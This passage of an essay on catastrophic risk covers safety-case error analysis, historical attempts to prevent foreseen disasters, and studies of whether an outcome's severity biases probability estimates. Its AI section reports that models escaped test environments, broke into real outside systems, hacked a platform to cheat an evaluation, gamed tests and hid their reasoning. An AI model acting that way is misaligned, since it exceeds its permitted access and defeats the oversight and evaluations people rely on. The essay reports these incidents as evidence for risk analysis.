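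The same division appears in work on moral encroachment, which gives moral considerations this role. *Belief, credence, and moral encroachment* (Fritz and Jackson 2020) updates Clifford's shipowner example with a shipbuilder who sends passengers to sea on evidence that makes the ship only 85% likely to be seaworthy. The wrongness of doing so may help explain why she can't rationally believe that the ship is seaworthy. Other philosophers make the more radical claim that a belief can itself wrong someone, for example by assuming that a black member of a club is one of its staff, and that this makes the belief irrational. Almost all of them exempt credence from this claim. Fritz and Jackson argue that they have no good reason to, because the arguments for the claim apply equally to belief and credence, but would prefer to drop the radical claim altogether.

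A few philosophers extend encroachment to probabilistic belief. Zoë Johnson King and Boris Babic hold that practical considerations can help determine which starting credences are rational for someone with no specific information. Sarah Moss's proposal is narrower. She thinks a credence can be knowledge, but that a credence about a person based only on statistics about their race is not, because morality requires the believer to consider that this person may be an exception. As Gao explains, such a credence may still be justified on this view, even though its moral features keep it from being knowledge.

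Someone who lets the stakes change their credences can be led into a guaranteed loss, a problem Gao discusses as a Dutch book. Suppose Anna is 90% sure that a cellar will stay dry this year, and pays $90 for a ticket worth $100 if it does. She then learns that a friend's paintings are in the cellar. She has no new evidence about damp, but because the stakes are higher she lowers her credence to 80% and sells the ticket back for $80. She has lost $10 whether or not the cellar floods. Someone whose confidence in a dry cellar rose with the stakes could lose money in the same way, by selling a ticket and then buying it back for more. Gao suggests that adjusting credences to the stakes could still be a sensible habit for people with limited time and memory. Goodsell and Hawthorne, however, argue that even a small moral effect on credence conflicts with widely accepted principles, such as the principle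 that credences should obey the laws of probability.

They also imagine an evil psychologist who has rigged a nuclear bomb to explode if you come to believe that the psychologist owns an even number of cars. You should do whatever it takes to avoid believing this, including knocking yourself unconscious, but the danger of the belief is not evidence that the number is odd.

Even if encroachment is correct, it doesn't support the view that an AI catastrophe is too bad to happen. If wrongly believing that an AI system is safe could kill everyone, encroachment makes that belief harder to justify.

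### A demand for evidence in aviation

Aircraft rules require stronger proof for more severe failures. The US rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires that any failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely be "extremely improbable", while failures that would make it harder for the crew to cope need only be "improbable". European guidance quoted by Sassofia (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one not expected to happen even once in the working lives of all aircraft of that type.

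In figures, this is about one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number came from. Faults in aircraft systems were causing about four serious accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, and divided the target equally among them:

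10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

So the figure combines past accidents, a hope of doing better and a round number. It does not describe any particular aircraft, and each manufacturer still bears the burden of proving that its own design meets the figure. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells designers to assume that further failures will follow the first on the same flight unless the combination "is shown to be extremely improbable". It also warns that a single safety technique is seldom enough. A later revision, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on how to justify the assumptions and data behind the calculations.

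People can easily mistake a safety requirement for evidence that it has been met, and some safety documents contain this mistake. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a Space Shuttle on any launch. Price recounts that after *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers to estimate the risk, and they put it at about 1 in 100.

A manufacturer can't show that an aircraft meets the aviation standard through test flights alone. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about 3 billion flight hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to log that many. Engineers instead test the parts, estimate how often each one fails, and infer the whole aircraft's failure rate from its design, but their reasoning could contain a mistake.

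### When the safety argument might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the risk if its own reasoning is right. The overall risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

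Suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it did. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about a thousand times what the report concluded, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues separate errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory,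 but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their test case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more strange matter. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there was a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Even if a mistake meant only a one in a million chance of disaster, the possibility of error would add 3 in a billion to the risk, more than the physicists' whole estimate.

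Ord and colleagues say that this analysis contained a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived similar natural collisions, and did not allow for what Bostrom and others later called the anthropic shadow. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden any great danger. Those who agree with Teruji Thomas may doubt that it was a flaw.

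The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a similar worry about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the main analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far greater than that.

Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk of disaster had to be for the collider to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the Earth then had 6.5 billion people, the risk had to be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

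This last probability is the weakest part of their case, and they admit that nobody has much idea what it should be. Even if the safety argument failed, people would still have other reasons to doubt that a collider could end the world, such as the long record of physics experiments that caused no catastrophe. A sceptic who puts this probability at one in a billion can ignore the correction. The collider's safe operation since then is weak evidence about the risk, because a few years without disaster are about equally likely whether the annual risk is one in a million or one in a billion.

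The formula doesn't include severity. A report that gave a one in a billion chance of a harmless spark would need the same correction, but nobody would bother to make it. High stakes make the correction worth working out and make it dangerous to rely on a single argument.

A second argument greatly reduces the risk if it is independent of the first. In the example above, another argument with its own 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would cut the risk from one in a million to about 2 in a billion. But if both arguments rest on a theory that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong, the risk stays above 5 in 10 million, however many arguments based on that theory are added. Mangano and his co-author Steven Giddings gave three safety arguments. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and we would already have seen signs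 of charged ones in nature. If both claims were wrong, the survival of very dense stars would show that the black holes grow too slowly to matter.

The same analysis applies to an AI developer's safety case, and the field is much younger than particle physics. Suppose a developer concludes that its system has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the developer's reasoning is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is about 0.1%, a thousand times the developer's figure. The possibility of error also counts against extreme pessimism. If an argument for a 99% chance of extinction has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is flawed, the overall risk is about 81%.

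### Whether this licenses unlimited precaution

To justify a precaution, someone has to give a reason to think that the danger is greater without it. Otherwise, since no argument is perfect, high enough stakes could seem to rule out doing anything. Ord and colleagues consider someone who is afraid to drop a pencil in case it destroys the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but nobody knows of any way that it could, either, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two fears cancel out.

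A rule based only on the worst case would justify unlimited precaution. One such rule in statistics is minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Jeffrey pointed out that this makes sense in a game against a malevolent opponent. The opposite rule, choosing the option with the best possible result, would suit a world arranged for the player's benefit. He thought both rules assume that Nature is sensitive to what people like and dislike, though he allowed that extreme caution is sometimes wise. Comparing p with C/L doesn't require that assumption, because p comes from evidence.

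Precautions can also be dangerous. Suppose a precaution costs C, removes the original danger and creates a new chance q of an equally large loss. It is then worth taking only when

p > C/L + q.

With C = 1, L = 1,000 and q = 0.3%, the line rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. As L grows, C/L shrinks towards zero but q does not. People who oppose a pause in AI development sometimes argue this way, for example that a pause would let a reckless rival take the lead. They need evidence for q, just as their opponents need evidence for p.

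Different institutions also have good reason to fear different errors. Price quotes Douglas's observation that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price infers that the burden of proof in the AI debate lies with those who want to set the danger aside. That follows if ignoring a real danger would do far more harm than taking a false one seriously. It clearly would if taking the danger seriously means paying for research, but the difference in harm is smaller if it means giving up medicines that AI would have discovered.

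The rule gives absurd results when L is astronomically large and p is tiny, as with the stranger in *Pascal's Mugging*. The line then falls below any probability that a person could estimate reliably, and people frightened by a terrible outcome tend to pay little attention to its probability. Price replies that claims about AI are different because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 1% should both take it. Their disagreement would affect the decision only if one of them could justify a figure below 0.1%.

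## Whether foreseen catastrophes have been prevented

Anyone who considers the risk from AI low because people will prevent a catastrophe needs evidence that such efforts usually work. The obvious source is the record of earlier dangers that people foresaw. The relevant facts in each case are who foresaw the danger, what they would have to give up to avert it, who had to act and how long they had.

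### Two warnings before 1914

Jan Bloch was a Warsaw banker who gave up finance and spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war. The journalist W. T. Stead published an abridged English version in 1899 and gave it a misleading title, *Is War Now Impossible?* Bloch thought that nations could still start a war between the great alliances, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy against France and Russia, but that neither side could win it. His claim did not cover colonial expeditions or small wars. In Stead's free rendering of their conversations, which opens the book, Bloch says it would be more accurate to call war impossible "except at the price of suicide".

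Bloch's reasons were mostly technical. Soldiers now had rifles that fired several shots without reloading, could kill at a mile and gave off no smoke. He cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards. He predicted that after terrible slaughter both armies would dig in, with ten million men under arms, and the outcome would depend on which population could keep feeding its soldiers and itself. He expected "not fighting, but famine", followed by the collapse of governments.

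He also thought the danger was already restraining people. He said German officers were so sure they would not survive a great war that there was hardly any war party among them. Rudyard Kipling had similarly told Stead that war would stop once somebody invented a machine that reliably killed half the men in every battle.

In *The Great Illusion*, the English journalist Norman Angell (1910) argued that a modern country cannot profit from conquest. Wealth depends on credit and contracts, so a conqueror who seizes it destroys much of its value and damages his own country's banks. If he leaves property alone, he gains nothing. When Germany annexed Alsace, for example, no individual German received Alsatian property as spoils. The preface to a later edition states that the argument is "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile".

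Newspapers still credited Angell with the opposite view. He protested in an article for the *Daily Mail* in 1911, and in a letter to the *Saturday Review* in March 1913 he said he considered war "extremely likely". He quoted from both in *The Fruits of Victory* (1921). Wyne (2014), in *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion*, defends him against the misquotation but also repeats a report that he announced in 1914 that European powers would never fight each other again. If he did say this, he contradicted his own book.

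Some critics thought the theory was dangerous because it was soothing. *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (Angell, 1912) quotes a 1912 speech in which Winston Churchill complained about people who had called the danger of war an illusion. The Balkan states had just gone to war despite everything that rulers and diplomats could do. Another critic in the book accused Angell of lulling the citizens of great countries "into false security".

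In June 1914 an assassin shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and by 4 August five great powers were at war. McMaster University's *Sir Norman Angell, a Lifelong Proponent of Peace* reports that Angell's Neutrality League, which wanted to keep Britain out, handed out half a million leaflets on 2 and 3 August, with no effect. About nine million soldiers died. The western front became a line of trenches, hunger spread in Germany and Austria, and four empires fell. Bloch had foreseen much of this, but he wrongly believed that neither side could win.

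Bloch and Angell were well known and had described the damage a war would do years in advance, but their warnings made little difference. A council of Russian military experts recommended Bloch's book for all staff officers, and many officers accepted his account of modern firepower but not his conclusion. When the crisis came, governments had about five weeks to respond. A government that backed down would immediately lose prestige and perhaps allies, while the damage from a war was uncertain and many leaders expected a short one. Angell had said that war would remain possible until nations recognised that it was futile. People respond to how bad they believe an outcome will be, and the leaders in 1914 did not believe Bloch's warning.

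Angell relied on a form of the prevention argument in one place, and it led him to a wrong prediction. He had expected self-interest to stop a victor from crippling a defeated enemy's economy, because the victor would suffer too. He wrote in 1910 that an invader could do such damage only as a punishment that was costly to himself or for the pleasure of inflicting misery. In 1921 he admitted that he had not expected the Allies to impose the terms they did, which by his account were impoverishing Germany and also hurting Britain and France.

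### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs were causing this loss. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later tightened this to an almost complete ban. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

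Several features of the ozone problem made it easy to solve. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, opposed regulation for years but began to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. The damage also built up slowly enough to allow 13 years between the first warning and the treaty.

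There is also good evidence that the danger was real. Paul Newman's team at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been destroyed by 2065. The simulation could be wrong in some details, but it is based on chemistry that researchers can test.

It is harder to say how much the severity of the danger contributed to protecting the ozone layer. Fear of skin cancer certainly helped, but cheap substitutes may have helped more. Many of the same governments came to regard climate change as at least as serious, yet they have moved much more slowly on it, largely because fossil fuels are much harder to replace.

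### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals. Governments and companies worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived.

People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs were necessary. Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, point out that some countries and many small businesses did far less than the United States or Britain and had no more trouble. Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries that started late had fewer old computers to worry about and could use software that others had already fixed. They can also point to machines that nobody fixed properly, such as a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. Staff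 wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The quiet New Year barely helps settle the argument. Suppose someone had been 50% sure that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and thought that the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing it. A quiet night was likely whether or not the danger was real, so it should lower the 50% only to about 49%. Places that did few repairs provide stronger evidence. If such a place had only a 30% chance of escaping a real danger, a quiet night there should lower the 50% to about 23%. If it was using software that others had repaired, so that its chance of escaping was 80%, the 50% should fall only to about 44%. The two sides disagree about which chance of escaping is closer to the truth.

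Even if the danger was as bad as the engineers feared, this was an unusually favourable case for prevention. Everyone knew the deadline. A bank that repaired its computers protected itself, whatever its rivals did, and it would have suffered most of the damage from leaving them unrepaired.

### The financial crisis

In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned a gathering of central bankers that changes in finance were encouraging bankers to take hidden risks. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, called the argument largely misguided. Two years later Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, explained why his bank was still financing risky deals: "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." A bank that stopped early would have lost business to its competitors without making the system much safer.

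Trust in prevention may have made matters worse. A commenter on *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* suggests that traders felt free to be reckless because they thought central banks had already solved the problem of recessions.

People did prevent the crisis from becoming a second Great Depression. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, governments and central banks lent and spent enormous sums. Unemployment in the United States peaked at 10%, compared with about 25% in the Depression. Officials who had studied the Depression knew what they were trying to avoid, which supports the prevention argument. But they had a second chance only because governments and most banks survived the initial crisis.

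### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence is meant to work the way Kipling hoped his machine would. Each side holds back because the other would retaliate, so the horror of nuclear war prevents it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and fear of retaliation is probably one of the main reasons.

Yet some of the escapes depended on individuals who might have decided differently. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare it for firing, and Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank who was also on board, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no way to check the report at the time, but he correctly told his superiors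 that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

Fear of a nuclear attack discourages anyone from starting a war on purpose. It also leads governments to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, in case the other side strikes first, and that readiness makes a mistake more dangerous. The severity of nuclear war therefore makes deliberate war less likely but accidental war more likely.

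There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but this is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. If the annual risk were 0.1%, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would be 93%. If it were 1%, the chance would still be 46%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, although the higher figure implies a 54% chance of nuclear war in the next 77 years and the lower one only 7%.

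| Danger | What prevention cost those who had to act | Who had to act | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European war | Backing down before a rival | Several rival governments | Years of warning, then five weeks | War |
| Ozone loss | Modest, once there were substitutes | A few manufacturers and most governments | 13 years from warning to treaty | Mostly prevented |
| Year 2000 problem | High, but each owner protected itself | Each owner separately | Several years, with a fixed date | Few failures, danger disputed |
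| Financial crisis | Profits that rivals would take | Many banks and regulators | About three years | Crisis, then a rescue |
| Nuclear war | Restraint in a crisis | A few leaders and officers | Minutes, in a false alarm | None so far |

In these cases, the severity of the outcome is a poor predictor of how well people handled the threat. A European war was far worse than a computer fault, but people handled the computer fault much better. They did best where those who paid for prevention also benefited from it, and where nobody had to trust a rival to do the same.

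### Why a longer list would not settle it

Five famous cases cannot establish a pattern, and fifty chosen for their fame would not be much better. Suppose people hear 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are about real dangers and 900 are false alarms, and they prevent 60 of the 100 real disasters. An optimist who counts every warning that came to nothing as a success will say that people prevent 96% of disasters. A pessimist who relies on memory will recall all 40 disasters that happened but perhaps only 10 of the 60 that people prevented, because prevented disasters are less memorable, and will conclude that people prevent only 20%. The true figure is 60%, but neither can easily find it.

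Even the individual cases are hard to classify. Readers of Schubert's essay argued about nearly every example. One reader cited the Cold War as a disaster that humanity foresaw and avoided. Another objected that several close calls followed by the surprise collapse of the Soviet Union hardly counted as finding a way to avoid it. They also disagreed about whether climate change was a disaster that had already happened. A third reader said that Malthus, remembered for wrongly predicting famine, had only said what would happen if population grew without limit. If so, his warning was conditional, and the lack of a famine doesn't refute it.

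Another commenter thought researchers could find out whether people underestimate prevention by gathering a representative sample of warnings and seeing how they turned out, though this would be hard. The researcher would have to choose the warnings without regard to the results, for example by taking every danger in several governments' risk registers for a given year. For each one, someone would have to estimate what would have happened without a response, preferably without knowing what did happen, and with evidence as good as the ozone chemistry. The sample should also include disasters that nobody foresaw, because otherwise it can't show how often people notice a danger in time.

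The sample also needs mild dangers alongside terrible ones, to show whether people prevent the terrible ones more often. If they prevent 60% of each, severity has made no difference. No sample could include a failure to prevent human extinction, so someone would still have to argue that what holds for wars and computer faults also holds for extinction.

### AI in 2025 and 2026

The case of AI is still unfolding. In 2025 international attention was mostly not on preventing an AI catastrophe. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes that November's Johannesburg summit, which the United States did not attend and where the leaders' declaration treated AI largely as a matter of economic development.

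The danger became much more visible in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

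These companies had strong reasons to contain their models and still failed, which counts against inferring a developer's success from its motives alone. But the incidents were small enough to learn from, and the companies did respond. Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI announced in November that it had paused some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI also introduced a system to monitor the computing jobs its models run inside the company and stop dangerous ones.

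Amodei then revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company that was three months ahead.

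Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives Anthropic little credit for the delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also released new models in September and November, after Amodei had first called for a slowdown. The writer accepts that the company delayed something, because its stock market filing in October had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. That filing is better evidence of restraint than a speech would be. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could reduce the company's revenue and let competitors gain ground.

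Not all competitors slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic contributes to the problem. It builds leading models partly to spread its safety practices to other companies, but this also encourages them to race.

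Holding back a finished model is a limited precaution. More than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios about employees who doubt that the companies' strongest models are safe to sell. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two of their worries, that training can teach models to game their tests and that the models increasingly hide their reasoning. Keeping such a model inside the company protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but the model can still deceive the people who work with it. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

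Governments have started to act too. On 29 September six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and said they would aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check the companies' progress against these dates.

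10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposal for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Under it, people would keep control of AI, developers would report dangers and incidents, and independent experts would check developers' work. G20 leaders would consider the compact in November 2027, though Burnham has conceded that the world can't wait that long to act. The compact would also need American support. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts this remark with Burnham's position.

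AI looks more like the case of the banks before 2008 than that of the ozone layer. Each company bears the burden of its own restraint but gains little safety unless its rivals hold back too. The time available is unknown but may be short, since Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors. The ozone treaty took 13 years. More encouragingly, several AI company leaders are openly asking for a slowdown, which hardly any bank leaders did in 2006.

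The greatest difference from the ozone case is that chemists knew how to replace CFCs, whereas nobody has a proven equivalent for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The events of 2026 are therefore better evidence that people have noticed the danger and will make some sacrifices to reduce it than that they are able to reduce it. In the earlier model of a response, suppose the danger is 30% if nobody acts, and people are 90% likely to notice it in time and 30% likely to be able to fix it. If the chance that they are willing to make the necessary sacrifices rises from 20% to 50%, the risk falls only from about 28% to 26%.

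Anthropic has reserved the option to extend its delay beyond January. If it did so because its safety work was not ready, even while losing customers to a rival's new model, that would be stronger evidence for the prevention argument than anything the companies have said so far.

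## Whether an outcome's badness sways probability estimates

The people who estimate the risk from AI would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else. Dread could lower their estimates by making them unwilling to believe in the outcome, or raise them by keeping it on their minds. Hardly anyone admits to reasoning from badness to probability, so psychologists test for it indirectly, by changing how bad an outcome would be while keeping the evidence about its probability the same. If people's estimates change, the severity must have affected them.

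### Poisoned apples

In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed people a picture of an orchard, drawn as a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells, each standing for an apple tree. Some people read that the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous fruit, and others that the fruit was only sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random. The grid stayed on the screen and showed the correct proportion of yellow trees, but it had too many cells to count quickly.

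People gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous than when they were sour. *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (Harris, 2009), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments in more detail, reports that severity accounted for about 9% of the variation between people in the first experiment, 4% in an exact repeat, and 2% in a larger version with 227 people. In one grid, fewer than 5% of the trees were bad, but people who read about sour apples guessed 13% on average, so the higher estimates for poisonous apples were even further from the truth.

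The effect disappeared when Harris changed the story. In the new version, a bomber short of fuel has to drop its bomb, which will either land harmlessly in a river or explode on the land beside it. Some people read that the land was a crowded city and others that it was empty fields, but in two experiments both groups gave about the same probability estimates.

Harris suspected that control explained the difference. The farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, but nobody could do anything about the bomb. In the next experiment, the apples were always deadly. Some people read that the farmer had run out of ways to protect his daughter, and others read that he wanted to use their estimate to decide whether to put up an electric fence. The second group gave higher estimates. A final experiment, about debris falling from air force training flights, produced a similar pattern,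 although the test of whether control changed the effect of severity was not statistically significant.

Harris, Corner and Hahn explain this by the harm each kind of error would do. If the farmer underestimates the danger, his daughter may die, but if he overestimates it, he only builds an unnecessary fence. Suppose someone looks at the grid and thinks the share of poisoned trees is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If errors in both directions are equally bad, the best answer is 50%. If each point of underestimation is three times as bad as a point of overestimation, the best answer is 55%, which has a three in four chance of being at least as high as the true share.

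On this account, people may believe the figure is about 50% but report 55% to be safe. That helps the farmer if he treats the number as their real estimate, but not if he adds his own safety margin. A forecaster who expects a government to act on an estimate of AI risk has the same reason to report a higher number.

### Shocks and losses

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, found an effect in the opposite direction in five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and said whether it tilted left or right. They knew that one of the two directions meant a one in three chance of an electric shock a few seconds later. Their answer could not affect the shock, and they could win money for accuracy, so they did best by reporting what they saw. They identified 72.3%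 of the harmless patterns correctly and 68.6% of the threatening ones.

The next three experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money. Across all four experiments, people identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. If half the patterns were threatening, these figures imply that people reported a threat about 46% of the time instead of 50%.

Wishful thinking was stronger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In the first three experiments, larger prizes for accuracy did not reduce it, even when the larger prize was 200 times the smaller one. In the fourth, people had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a picture held more red or blue dots, and larger prizes reduced wishful thinking among those who responded by working harder and becoming more accurate.

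Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people report more anxiety, but it did not significantly increase their wishful thinking. Extinction would therefore not necessarily produce the most denial, even though it is the worst imaginable outcome. In the fifth experiment, researchers described the same payments as either losses or gains. People who faced losses again engaged in wishful thinking, while those who could gain were slightly pessimistic.

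### Guesses and probabilities

Older experiments mostly offered people something to gain. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed the ones in which people judged outcomes they could not control. In a typical experiment, a player knows what proportion of a pack is picture cards, and wins or loses something if the next card drawn is a picture card.

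When researchers asked players to predict the card, wanting a card multiplied the odds of predicting it by about 2.3. So if half the players predict a picture card when it would bring them a loss, about 69% predict one when it would bring them a gain. But when researchers asked for a probability, the average effect was almost exactly zero. A player who has to guess at even odds is no less likely to be right if he names the card he wants, and he can do so while knowing that the chance is 50%. Outside games of chance, Krizan and Windschitl found a small effect on probabilities too, but from only five samples.

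They also warn against inferring wishful thinking from the fact that people often expect what they want. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted that their candidate would win. Hope may have shaped these predictions, but voters may also have heard mostly from people who agreed with them, or come to support the candidate they expected to win. The same problem affects any attempt to infer wishful thinking from AI researchers' opinions. Someone who works at an AI company and thinks the risk is low may have taken the job because of that belief.

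Krizan and Windschitl exclude cases where people have real control over the outcome, because desire can then be a good reason to raise an estimate. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder and so is more likely to win, and the prevention argument applies the same reasoning to catastrophes.

A large body of research seems to show that people think misfortunes happen mainly to others. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, show how the usual method can produce this result from people who make no mistakes. Suppose 6% of people will get lung cancer and everybody knows their own fate. Asked to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3, the unlucky 6% choose +3 and the other 94% choose −1. The average answer is then

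0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76,

which researchers would read as optimism, although every answer is reasonable.

Harris and colleagues ran five studies designed to avoid or account for such problems, and found no motivated optimism in any of them. In one study, students looked at a grid of hospital beds and estimated the chance of getting an infected one. Those who imagined themselves as the patient gave slightly higher estimates than those who imagined a student called Sarah.

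In another study, 200 people considered a game in which a player draws a counter four times from a bag of six, one of them red, and puts it back after each draw. They estimated the chance of drawing the red counter at least once. The average estimate was 45.7% when a red counter meant losing £5, and 37.2% when nothing was at stake. The correct answer is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, so people facing a loss were more accurate on average. A repeat with 240 people did not find this overall effect of severity.

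### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | What people judged | Could anyone act on the estimate? | Effect of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, Corner and Hahn | Poisoned trees in a visible grid | Yes | Higher estimates |
| Harris | Where a bomb would land | No | None found |
| Engelmann and colleagues | A pattern, usually shown briefly | No | Fewer threats recognised |
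| Krizan and Windschitl | Games of chance | No | Hopeful guesses, but no average change in probabilities |
| Harris and colleagues | Drawing a red counter | No | Higher estimates, but not in the repeat |

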